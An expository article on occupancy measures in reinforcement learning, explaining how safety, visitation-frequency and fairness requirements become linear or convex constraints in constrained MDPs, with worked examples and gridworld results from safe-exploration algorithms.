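# Writing safety, fairness and visitation requirements as constraints on state occupancy

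## What is an occupancy measure, and how does a rule about states become a constraint on it?

An occupancy measure is a table of the share of time an agent spends in each state of its environment and on each action there. The idea came from operations research around 1960 and is now a standard tool in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. It is useful for safety and fairness because much of what people want from an automated system concerns where the system goes and how often. These requirements are awkward to express as rewards, since someone has to decide, for example, how many points to deduct for a flat battery. With an occupancy measure, the same requirement is a limit on one number, the share of time the agent spends with a flat battery.

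Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) sort these requirements into three groups in *Learning Density-Based Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*. Safety requirements keep a system out of bad states, such as a robot's low-power status. Frequency requirements fix the share of time spent in a state. For example, a robot should run in high-efficiency mode 30% of the time. Fairness requirements make two states equally common, such as green lights in two directions at a crossroads or a drone team's use of two charging stations.

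### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one decision-maker. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in s′ after taking a in s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A start distribution μ(s) gives the chance of beginning in each state.

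The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The return is the expected sum of these weighted rewards. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if those probabilities don't change over time.

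In a Markov game, several players act in one environment. Each player has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on the joint action, which is the list of all players' actions at that step. A joint policy gives the probability of each joint action in each state. For counting visits, it is equivalent to a single agent's policy over the joint actions (64 per state for three players with four actions each), so nearly everything below also applies to games.

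In the example used throughout, an agent starts at a hub. It goes to station L with probability p or to station R with probability 1 − p, returns to the hub on the next step, and chooses again, so p fully specifies the policy. The agent receives a reward of 3 for each step at L, 1 for each step at R, and 0 for each step at the hub. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

### Three ways to count visits

The occupancy measure of a policy, in its scaled discounted form, is

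x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

Summing x(s,a) over actions gives the state occupancy, d(s) = Σₐ x(s,a). The factor 1 − γ makes the values of x(s,a) sum to 1 over all states and actions, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If the run ended with probability 1 − γ after every step, d(s) would be the probability that it ended in s.

In the example the agent is at the hub on every even step, so

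d(hub) = (1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 + γ) = 1/1.9 = 0.526.

On every odd step it is at L with probability p and at R otherwise. Those steps have weights γ, γ³, γ⁵ and so on, so d(L) = 0.9p/1.9 = 0.474p and d(R) = 0.474(1 − p).

Papers use different forms, often without stating which. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses the scaled form. Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their table sums to 1/(1 − γ), and they call the state totals the state density. A third form, used in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020), has no discounting. It is the expected fraction of the first T steps that the agent spends on each state-action pair, as T grows without limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*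 (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) studies episodes of fixed length and keeps a separate table of probabilities for every time step. For the two stations, the three infinite-horizon forms are as follows.

| Form | Sum of the table | Hub | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, scaled | 1 | 0.526 | 0.474p | 0.474(1 − p) |
| Discounted, unscaled | 10 | 5.26 | 4.74p | 4.74(1 − p) |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5p | 0.5(1 − p) |

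The differences between conventions can make a rule impossible to meet. In the long-run average, every policy spends exactly half its time at the hub. In the discounted form, every policy has an occupancy of 0.526 there, because the run begins at the hub and early steps weigh more. A rule requiring d(hub) = 0.5 is therefore always met under the long-run average but can't be met under the discounted form.

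### The flow constraints

A table of non-negative numbers that sums to 1 is an occupancy measure only if it also satisfies the flow constraints, one equation for each state. These equations rule out tables that the agent could not produce. For example, the agent cannot spend half its time at L and none at the hub, because the only road to L runs through the hub.

To derive them, ask how the agent can come to be in state s. It may start there, with probability μ(s). At any later step it is in s only because, one step earlier, it was in some state s′, took some action a′, and moved to s. Each arrival comes one step after the departure that caused it, so it carries one extra factor of γ. Adding up the discounted weights gives

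Σₐ x(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′. Time spent in a state equals the share that starts there plus the discounted inflow. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these equations as conditions that keep probability mass consistent with the transition probabilities. For the two stations they read

d(hub) = 0.1 + 0.9 [d(L) + d(R)]

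d(L) = 0.9 x(hub, go to L)

d(R) = 0.9 x(hub, go to R).

Adding the last two equations gives d(L) + d(R) = 0.9 d(hub). Substituting this into the first gives d(hub) = 0.1 + 0.81 d(hub), so d(hub) = 0.1/0.19 = 0.526. This matches the earlier figure but doesn't require an infinite sum. Adding the equations over all states shows that the table must sum to 1, so we don't need to impose that separately. In the long-run average form, the start term and the factor γ disappear, so Singh and colleagues have to add "the entries sum to 1" as a separate condition.

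### From the table back to a policy

The flow constraints would be of limited use if some of their solutions were tables that no policy could produce. There are none. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give a direct proof that every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, which comes from dividing each entry by its state total:

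π(a|s) = x(s,a) / d(s).

Once the policy is fixed in this way, the flow constraints become a system of linear equations in the state totals d(s) alone, with as many equations as unknowns. Because γ is below 1, that system has exactly one solution. The true state occupancy of π and the table's state totals both solve it, so they are equal.

The division fails where d(s) = 0. Suppose the agent can also wait at station R for another step, and does so with probability q. If p = 1, the agent never reaches R, both entries for R are zero, and every value of q produces the same table. The table therefore determines the policy only at states the agent reaches. Singh and colleagues assign the other states an action fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues call the recovered policy unique, and both *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) and *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled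 Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describe a one-to-one match between stationary policies and occupancy measures. These claims hold when every state receives some visits, for instance because the start distribution gives each state a positive probability. This matters for safety rules because a solution under which the agent never visits a dangerous state doesn't specify what the agent should do if a slip or a modelling error puts it there.

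Because the flow constraints are linear, the average of two valid tables is also valid, but its policy is usually not the average of the two policies. Suppose one policy always goes to L, while another goes to R on the first step and stays there. The first has d(hub) = 0.526, and the second, which visits the hub only once, has d(hub) = 0.1. Averaging the tables gives d(hub) = 0.313, of which 0.263 belongs to the action "go to L", so the recovered policy goes to L with probability 0.84 rather than 0.5. Syed and colleagues used this construction to simplify the output of earlier algorithms for apprenticeship learning, where an agent tries to do at least as well as an expert without knowing the reward. Those algorithms produced a distribution over policies, from which one policy was drawn at the start of the run. Averaging the tables gives a single stationary policy with the same expected return.

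If a coin toss at the start picks between the two policies, half of all runs never reach R, whereas under the single recovered policy every run eventually gets stuck there. The table is the same in both cases because it records averages over runs.

### Planning as a linear program

The other useful fact is that expected return is linear in occupancy. Each visit to a state-action pair earns that pair's reward, so expected reward is the sum of rewards weighted by visits. Efroni and colleagues prove it in three lines, using nothing beyond the rule that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. In the scaled form,

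return = Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) / (1 − γ).

For the two stations this is 10 × [3 × 0.474p + 0.474(1 − p)] = 4.74(1 + 2p), which rises from 4.74 at p = 0 to 14.2 at p = 1.

The division by 1 − γ is easy to forget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) omits it. The survey defines the return as the full discounted sum and the occupancy in its scaled form, then equates the return with Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) and writes cost limits the same way. At γ = 0.9, a limit moved from one side of that equation to the other is wrong by a factor of ten. Bai and colleagues scale the return as well, so they don't need the division.

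Return is generally not linear in the policy. It is linear in p here because every round trip takes two steps. If the agent can also wait at R, d(R) becomes 0.9(1 − p) d(hub)/(1 − 0.9q), and d(hub) depends on both p and q. Return is then a ratio of polynomials in the two probabilities, and the ratio gets more complicated with every further choice. In terms of occupancy, return is still ten times the weighted sum 3d(L) + d(R). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that, in general, the same planning problem is non-convex in the policy's parameters but a linear program in occupancy.

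A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the entries x(s,a), and we maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) subject to x(s,a) ≥ 0 and the flow constraint at every state. Dividing each x(s,a) in the solution by the total for state s gives an optimal policy. Every linear program has a paired program called its dual, and here the dual's unknowns are the state values, which are the returns the agent can expect from each state onward. More familiar planning methods compute these values by repeated approximation.

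According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and colleagues, linear programming finds an exact solution in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the model's description. For value iteration and policy iteration, the textbook gives a polynomial bound only for a fixed γ. The linear program has one unknown per state-action pair, and Efroni and colleagues expect it to require too much computation when there are very many states. It also requires the transition probabilities, which, as Bai and colleagues point out, a designer in a realistic setting usually does not have. Much of the later literature consists of learning methods that aim at the same solution without writing the program down.

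In a game, the unknowns are x(s,a) for joint actions a, and the flow constraints keep their form. These constraints allow every joint policy, including those in which the players coordinate their choices. If the players must choose independently, the joint action probabilities in each state must be the product of the players' individual policies, which is not a linear condition. Each player also has its own return, so the program needs some notion of equilibrium in place of a single objective.

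### Adding limits

The linear program is about as old as the theory of MDPs. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, introduced an unknown for each state-decision pair, equal to the pair's joint probability. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), applied the method to an inventory control problem. Manne's program, like one that De Ghellinck published in 1960, concerned long-run averages. D'Epenoux gave the discounted version the same year, according to the history in Kallenberg (2012), *Derman's book as inspiration*. Derman (1962) showed for several control problems that the best rules belong to a restricted class and that linear programming finds them. Derman's 1970 book devoted a chapter to state-action frequencies and problems with constraints, which Kallenberg treats as the starting point for the study of constrained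 MDPs.

Most current work cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. A constrained MDP has one or more costs c(s,a) in addition to the reward, and it limits the expected total of each cost. Expected cost is linear in occupancy for the same reason that return is, so each limit adds one linear constraint to the linear program. If the cost is 1 in a chosen state and 0 elsewhere, the expected cost is the occupancy of that state. A limit on visits is therefore a cost limit, and Altman's theory applies to it directly.

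Adding limits can make it necessary for an optimal policy to randomise. Without them, some deterministic policy, which takes one fixed action in each state, is always optimal. In the example, the agent should go to L every time. The valid tables form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. The deterministic policies are at the corners, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner. An added limit may exclude the best corner, and the best remaining point can then lie part of the way along an edge, where the agent has to randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with the general result that a finite constrained MDP has an optimal stationary policy, which may need to be random.

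The result does not always hold when the criterion is the long-run average. Derman proved it for unichain problems, in which every policy leads the agent into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Kallenberg gives a three-state example outside this class where it fails. The agent can never leave state 2. From state 3 it can stay or move to 2, and from state 1 it can go to either. The starting probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 are 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16, and the aim is to maximise the share of time in state 2 without exceeding one half. A stationary policy that leaves state 3 with any positive probability is certain to end up in state 2, so its long-run share is 1, which breaks the limit. A stationary policy that never leaves state 3 reaches at most 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The optimum of exactly one half requires a policy that changes with time, leaving state 3 with probability 1/9 on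 the first step and never afterwards. Kallenberg notes that with discounting, a stationary optimal policy always exists if some policy meets the limits.

Zhang and colleagues first state their safety, frequency and fairness requirements as counts of visits along a single run. The versions that fit into the linear program constrain expected, discounted shares instead. With limits chosen for illustration, the two stations give one rule of each kind:

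- A ceiling, d(L) ≤ 0.2: the agent spends at most a fifth of its discounted time at L.
- A target, d(R) = 0.1: the agent spends a tenth of its discounted time at R.
- An equality, d(L) = d(R): the two stations get the same share.

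## How is a rule to stay out of certain states written?

The ceiling on station L extends to any group of states. Let U be the set of undesired states, for instance every state in which a robot's battery is nearly flat, or every steep cell on a map. The rule is that their summed occupancy must not exceed a limit δ:

Σ d(s) ≤ δ, where the sum runs over the states s in U.

As with a single state, a limit on the total occupancy of a set U of undesired states gives a constrained MDP, with a cost of 1 in each state in U and 0 elsewhere. This adds one inequality to the linear program, however many states U contains. Because the limit applies to the sum, the agent can use all of the permitted occupancy in one state. A designer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each state, and can assign costs above 1 to states they consider worse than others.

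*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) states the same rule without discounting, for episodes that end. It limits the expected number of visits per episode, which suits a machine that can tolerate a hazardous condition a fixed number of times between services. In the scaled form, a limit of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 allows one discounted visit per run.

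If the rule for the two stations is d(L) ≤ 0.1, then p can be at most 0.211, because d(L) = 0.474p. The return, 4.74(1 + 2p), rises with p, so the best choice is p = 0.211, which gives a return of 6.74, against 14.2 without the rule. In the scaled form, which multiplies returns by 1 − γ, these are 0.674 and 1.421. The rule lowers the agent's return by a little over half. A limit of 0.474 or more would not lower it at all, because d(L) is at most 0.474 under any policy.

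### Why the best policy usually randomises

This example has only two deterministic stationary policies. Always going to L breaks the limit, while always going to R earns a return of 4.74 but uses none of the allowance. Randomising lets the agent use the allowance exactly, which raises the return by 2 points.

In larger problems with one limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. This is because some optimal table still lies at a corner of the feasible region, and a corner has no more non-zero entries than binding equations. The binding equations are one flow constraint per state, plus the limit if the agent reaches it. Every state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero entry, so at most one entry is left over. Each further limit can add one more randomised choice.

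Other optimal policies may randomise in more states. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) studies an example with three states. In each state the agent can stay, which has no reward or cost, or move on, which has both. With average cost limited to 0.2, the paper's optimal policy sometimes stays in each of the three states. Since staying has the same reward and cost in every state, the agent could do all its staying in one state and earn the same reward.

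### A limit of zero

When δ = 0, the rule restricts which states and actions the agent may use at all. Occupancies cannot be negative, so a sum of zero means that every state in U has zero occupancy. The flow constraints then require the starting share and every inflow of such a state to be zero, since none of these can be negative either. The agent therefore must not start in U, and in the states it reaches it must not take any action that has any chance of leading into U.

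A designer can work out the permitted actions without a linear program:

1. Delete the states in U.
2. Delete every action that might lead to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

The deletions leave an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal deterministic policy. In the two-station example, the procedure deletes the action "go to L", and the agent shuttles between the hub and R for a return of 4.74. If the deletions reach a state where a run can start, the rule is infeasible, meaning no policy satisfies it.

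Noise easily makes a zero limit infeasible. Chow and colleagues use a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles in which, 5% of the time, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell. Any action taken next to an obstacle might therefore land the agent on it, so the procedure deletes the cells around the obstacle, then the cells around those, and eventually the starting cell. This happens even with a single obstacle if a series of random moves could take the agent to it.

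Positive limits can be infeasible too. If "go to R" leads to L one time in ten, d(L) cannot fall below 0.047. Solving an ordinary MDP whose only objective is to minimise time in U gives the smallest feasible limit.

When nobody knows in advance which actions are safe, the agent can try to learn which ones are. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model of which actions are permissible and blocks the rest. The share of episodes with a forbidden action was higher early in training, before the model had learned which actions to block, then fell rapidly to near zero. It was always lower than with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, or with a version of PPO that penalises violations.

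### Visits, discounted visits and ever entering

"Keep out of U" can refer to three quantities. The expected number of visits counts every step the agent spends in U. The occupancy measure gives the discounted number of visits. The probability of ever entering U does not depend on what happens after the first visit. For the policy that just meets d(L) ≤ 0.1, with p = 0.211, the three values are:

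| Quantity | First ten round trips | Endless run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to L | 2.11 | unlimited |
| Discounted visits to L | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Probability of at least one visit | 0.91 | 1 |

A policy that spends only a tenth of its discounted time at L has a 91% chance of going there within ten round trips, since 1 − 0.789¹⁰ = 0.907. The limit of 0.1 therefore offers almost no protection if a single visit would be a disaster.

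A limit on expected visits can nevertheless limit entry. Chow and colleagues point out that

P(the agent ever enters U) ≤ expected number of visits to U.

On any single run, the number of visits is at least 1 if the agent enters U and 0 if it does not. Averaged over runs, the expected number of visits is therefore at least the probability of entering U. A limit of 0.05 expected visits per episode guarantees that the agent enters U in at most 5% of episodes. Limits of 1 or more guarantee nothing about entry, and Chow and colleagues set theirs at 1 and 5 in their learning tests. A low probability of entry does not guarantee a low expected number of visits. An agent that enters U in 1% of episodes and stays for 100 steps each time averages one visit per episode.

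The inequality requires undiscounted visits in episodes that end. In the table, the discounted count for ten round trips is 0.88, which is below the 0.91 probability of entry. A weaker version survives discounting. An entry at or before step T adds at least γᵀ to the discounted count, so

P(the agent enters U by step T) ≤ d(U) / ((1 − γ)γᵀ),

where d(U) is the summed occupancy of U. The tenth chance to visit L comes at step 19. To hold the probability of a visit by then to 5%, this bound requires δ = 0.0007. A direct calculation gives δ = 0.0024, so the bound is between three and four times stricter than necessary, but it applies to any MDP.

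Chow and colleagues also give an exact method. They add one bit to every state to record whether the agent has been in U, and they assign a cost of 1 to the first entry only. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever entering U, and the linear program works as before with twice as many states. Further time in U after the first entry adds no cost, so if the damage grows with time spent there, the designer needs a limit on visits as well.

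In many problems, entering U ends the episode, as when a robot falls down a stairwell. Treating the hazard as a state that the agent can never leave keeps the occupancies summing to 1. If the agent enters it at step τ, it spends all its remaining discounted time there, which is (1 − γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + …) = γ^τ. The occupancy of the hazard is therefore a discounted failure probability, equal to the average of γ^τ over all runs, with runs that never reach the hazard counted as zero.

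If L were such a hazard, the same rule, d(L) ≤ 0.1, would allow only p = 0.023 instead of 0.211. The agent would still have a 21% chance of failing within ten round trips, and it would be certain to fail eventually. Late failures hardly count towards the limit, since one at step 44 has a weight of about 0.01. A designer who cares equally about failures at any time should use finite episodes without discounting, where the occupancy of a hazard that ends the episode is the probability of failure.

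### What the rule did in gridworlds

Researchers have mostly tested these constraints on gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Zheng and Ratliff's gridworld crudely models a rover on Mars. The rover earns a reward of 1 for reaching a destination, then returns to its starting point. Steep cells have higher average costs, and moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The constraint limits the average cost per step, which stands in for the chance of stepping onto a steep slope.

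Their algorithm, C-UCRL, knows the transition probabilities but has to learn the rewards and costs. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent follows a baseline policy, which the designer must supply and which must be safe, for a fixed number of steps.
2. It estimates the reward and cost of every state-action pair and raises both estimates by a margin that shrinks as observations accumulate.
3. It solves the linear program for long-run averages with these raised figures and follows the resulting policy, for longer in each successive round.

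Raising the rewards encourages the agent to try actions it has rarely taken, and raising the costs keeps it from underestimating risk. If the margins are wide enough, the true costs lie below the raised ones, so a policy that meets the limit with the raised costs also meets it with the true ones. Zheng and Ratliff prove that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit with the true costs. The proof assumes that the linear program has a solution in every round, but it may have none at the start, when the margins are wide. In that case, they keep running the baseline until it meets the limit with the raised costs.

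The best policy without a constraint always takes the northern route, over the slopes, while the best policy under the constraint mixes that route with a safer one to the west. C-UCRL began with a baseline that chose each route half the time, and it converged to the best mix. Zheng and Ratliff also ran an older algorithm, UCRL2, which maximised the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. It settled permanently on one route, so it either broke the limit or gave up a lot of reward. In the three-state problem, where they set the required probability of safety at 90%, C-UCRL never broke the limit of 0.2.

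C-UCRL's guarantee depends on knowing the transition probabilities. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) drops that requirement. Its method, posterior sampling, maintains a probability distribution over possible transition models. At the start of each episode, it draws one model at random, solves the linear program for that model, and follows the resulting policy. If no policy can meet the limit in the drawn model, the agent heads for the state it has visited least, to learn more. Provodin and colleagues tested the method on two rover grids and on the Box grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017). In all three, reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start, and the limit applies to the long-run share of steps.

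| Grid | Undesired states | Limit | Fast route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, 4 × 4 | Steep cells | 0.2 | Up, across steep cells | Left, around them |
| Rover, 8 × 8 | Steep cells | 0.1 | Up, across steep cells | Around them |
| Box | Any state with the box in a corner | 0.6 | Down, pushing the box into a corner | Left, pushing the box where the agent can still move it back |

On all three grids, the best policy under the limit mixes the two routes. On the rover grids, posterior sampling and C-UCRL both converged to that mix, and their average costs met the limits in the long run. On the Box grid, posterior sampling found the mix, but C-UCRL learned the safe route and kept to it, so it stayed within the limit but lost reward at a nearly constant rate.

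The comparison puts C-UCRL at a disadvantage. To treat all the algorithms equally, Provodin and colleagues made C-UCRL estimate the transition probabilities and gave it a random baseline instead of a safe one, so its guarantee no longer applied. *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in an earlier version of the tests, C-UCRL still kept within the limits on the rover grids throughout learning. That version used a limit of 0.2 on the Box grid, and C-UCRL got stuck on the safe route there as well.

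The Box grid also shows why the choice of δ matters. Leike and colleagues designed it to test whether an agent avoids irreversible side effects, and a box in a corner stays there until the next round. A limit of 0.6 lets the agent trap the box in some rounds, as long as the box spends no more than 60% of all steps in a corner. According to the 2022 paper, the safe route has a cost of zero, so a designer who wanted the agent never to trap the box could have set the limit to zero.

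### Keeping to the limit while learning

Posterior sampling does not guarantee that each policy it tries is safe. In a two-state example with the tightest limit any policy could meet, its average cost fluctuated around the limit. Another method, which dropped the limit whenever no policy could meet it in the sampled model, severely violated the limit.

The total violation during learning depends on how the excess over the limit is added up. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, in which episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, from hard violation, which counts only the excesses. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 0.4. After 1,000 episodes its soft violation is zero, while its hard violation is 500 × 0.2 = 100 and still growing. The 2024 paper by Provodin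 and colleagues is ambiguous on this point. Its formula adds up the excess at every step with no offsetting, so even the optimal policy on the 4 × 4 grid would add 0.8 each time it crossed a steep cell, but its proof bounds the plain sum, in which safe steps offset risky ones.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (October 2026) bounds hard violation by modifying a learning algorithm so that the weight it gives the constraint responds only to estimated excesses, not to amounts under the limit. Total hard violation then grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, though individual policies may still break the limit.

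To rule that out, Chow and colleagues start with a baseline policy that meets the limit and calculate the expected number of further visits to U from every state. They then spread the unused visits over the expected length of the episode. If the baseline makes 2 visits in 50 steps and the limit is 5, each step gets an extra 0.06. This gives every state a budget of future visits, which they call a Lyapunov function, after a tool from control theory. At each state, count 1 if the state is in U and 0 otherwise, then add the average budget of the next state. A new policy qualifies if this sum never exceeds the current state's budget. Adding these inequalities over the episode shows that the expected total stays within the limit. The new policy can then serve as the next baseline.

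With a known model, this procedure provably never leaves the set of safe policies. Chow and colleagues also tested versions that learn with neural networks, on the 25 × 25 grid with limits of 1 and 5 visits. To make the task harder, they started from a random policy, which might not be safe. Once the agent had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. Methods based on an adjustable penalty broke the limit more often during training.

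Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, now prove a stronger result for agents that know neither the transition probabilities nor the costs. With high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the limit, from the first episode to the last. Their setting has several rewards to balance, but the safety argument does not depend on that. The agent must know one policy that keeps strictly below the limit, and that policy's expected cost. In each episode it works out a promising candidate policy and a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode and follows either the safe policy or the candidate throughout. The probability of choosing the safe policy is

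(pessimistic cost − limit) / (pessimistic cost − cost of the safe policy),

which is just enough to bring the average down to the limit. With a pessimistic cost of 0.5, a limit of 0.2 and a safe policy that costs 0.1, the agent plays safe with probability 0.3/0.4 = 75%.

"Every policy" therefore includes the coin toss. In the other 25% of episodes, the agent follows a candidate that may well exceed the limit on its own. The guarantee concerns expected cost, so single runs can exceed the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same kind of mixing to reach zero violation when rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. Its proof also shows that the weight on the agent's own candidate stays above a fixed minimum, so the agent does not retreat permanently to the safe policy.

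Safety of this kind slows learning, by an amount that depends on how far below the limit the safe policy lies. Li and colleagues prove a bound on lost performance in which halving that margin quadruples the term that comes from staying safe. They also relax the assumptions. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its margin, it can run that policy for a while to estimate the margin, and it still never breaks the limit. If it knows no safe policy, it has to find one by trial and error and may break the limit while searching. The total violation then stays below a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes but is large when even the safest policy only narrowly meets the limit.

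## How are required frequencies and balanced coverage written?

A ceiling keeps an agent away from a state, and a lower limit makes it go there. If G is the set of states in which a robot inspects a boiler, and the robot must spend at least a share l of its time on inspections, the rule is

Σ d(s) ≥ l, where the sum runs over the states s in G.

This adds one linear inequality to the program. At least one policy must be able to meet the limit. In the two-station example, no policy can raise d(R) above 0.474, so a lower limit of 0.5 is infeasible. As with ceilings, we can find the tightest feasible limit by solving an ordinary MDP, in this case one that maximises time in G.

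Requiring an exact share replaces the inequality with an equation. For the robot that should run in high-efficiency mode 30% of the time, the occupancies of the states in that mode must sum to 0.3. An equation sets a lower and an upper limit at the same value, and often only one of them reduces the return. The agent earns less at R than at L, so requiring exactly 0.3 at R leads to the same best policy as requiring at least 0.3. At L, requiring at least 0.3 doesn't reduce the return, but requiring exactly 0.3 lowers it from 14.2 to 10.7.

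The constraint depends on which total the share is taken from. If 30% of the agent's station visits should be to R, the constraint is d(R) = 0.3 [d(L) + d(R)], which gives p = 0.7. If the constraint is d(R) = 0.3, the agent goes to R on 63% of its trips, because the total then includes time at the hub. Both constraints are linear in d.

A band sets a lower and an upper limit on the occupancy of a state or a group of states, and a designer can give every state its own band. Bands interact through the flow constraints. For example, if L and R must each have an occupancy between 0.2 and 0.3, the lower limit at R reduces the optimal occupancy of L from 0.3 to 0.274.

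A designer who wants the whole pattern of visits to resemble a target distribution d* can limit the distance between the two, for example the Euclidean distance:

√( Σ (d(s) − d*(s))² ) ≤ ε.

For even coverage, d* is the uniform distribution. A minimum entropy also encourages even coverage:

−Σ d(s) ln d(s) ≥ h.

Entropy is zero when the agent spends all its time in one state and reaches its maximum, ln n, when it divides its time equally among n states. It equals ln n minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, so requiring a minimum entropy is the same as setting a maximum for that divergence. Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for exploration the entropy of the state occupancy makes more sense than that of the full state-action table, since the aim is usually to visit states evenly, whatever the actions.

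The table applies each form to the two stations, with limits chosen for illustration.

| Form | Rule | Type | Best p | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | d(R) ≥ 0.1 | Linear | 0.789 | 12.2 |
| Exact share | d(R) = 0.3 | Linear | 0.367 | 8.2 |
| Band for every state | Hub 0.5 to 0.6, each station 0.2 to 0.3 | Linear | 0.578 | 10.2 |
| Distance from a target | Euclidean distance from uniform ≤ 0.25 | Convex | 0.622 | 10.6 |
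| Minimum entropy | Entropy ≥ 1.0 | Convex | 0.645 | 10.8 |

### Linear, convex and neither

A rule is convex if the average of any two permitted tables is also permitted. Linear rules are convex and have the flat boundaries that a linear program needs. Rules based on Euclidean distance or entropy have curved boundaries, so the problem becomes a convex program, which standard solvers handle when the transition probabilities are known. Limits on some other distances can be written as linear rules. Limiting the largest difference from the target in any state is the same as giving every state a band of equal width. Limiting the sum of the absolute differences takes one extra unknown per state.

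Curved limits can require more randomisation than linear ones. With linear limits, some optimal policy needs at most one extra randomised choice per limit. If the hub led to ten stations, a single entropy limit strict enough to lower the return would make the agent visit all ten, because the first few visits to a station raise entropy faster than they reduce reward.

Other rules are neither linear nor convex. "Spend at least 0.4 at one station or the other" permits always going to L and always going to R, but not the average of the two, which gives each station only 0.237. Averaging two permitted occupancies can also break an upper limit on entropy, a minimum distance from a target, or a requirement that the policy be deterministic. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023), a software tool for problems of this kind, handles the last requirement with a mixed-integer program,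 in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such programs are generally much harder to solve than linear ones.

Geist and colleagues use the name concave utility reinforcement learning for maximising any concave function of occupancy. Such functions include ordinary reward, entropy and closeness to an expert's behaviour. The objective is generally not concave in the policy but is concave in occupancy, a property that *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls hidden convexity. Because of this property, an occupancy that no small change can improve is the best overall.

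When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from samples. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend their earlier work on linear limits to convex ones. They tighten every limit by a small margin so that the final policy still meets the original limit despite learning error. The number of samples grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in the objective. The method needs a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action, and a policy must exist that meets every limit with room to spare. Because the slope of entropy is infinite at zero occupancy, Bai and colleagues add a small constant to each occupancy before taking the logarithm.

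### Steady-state planning

Steady-state planning requires long-run frequencies, the undiscounted form of occupancy, to stay within set ranges. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) lists uses such as aircraft maintenance, where the failure rate of components must stay below a threshold, and network routing with limits on delay and lost data. These systems run indefinitely, so there is no reason to give their early steps more weight.

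In unichain problems, where the agent can settle in only one group of states, the linear program for long-run averages works with bands added. The difficulty starts when the agent can settle in one of several closed regions, meaning sets of states that it never leaves once inside. Its long-run frequencies then depend on where it starts and which region it enters. The standard program, which Kallenberg studied in 1983, therefore uses two tables. Table x holds the long-run frequencies, and table y tracks how the starting probability moves around before the agent settles. For every state s,

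Σₐ x(s,a) = Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

Σₐ x(s,a) + Σₐ y(s,a) = μ(s) + Σ P(s|s′,a′) y(s′,a′).

The second equation requires that all probability that starts in s or arrives there either settles in s or moves on. In each state where the total of x over actions is positive, the policy chooses each action with probability equal to its x value divided by that total. In the other states, the same calculation is done with y.

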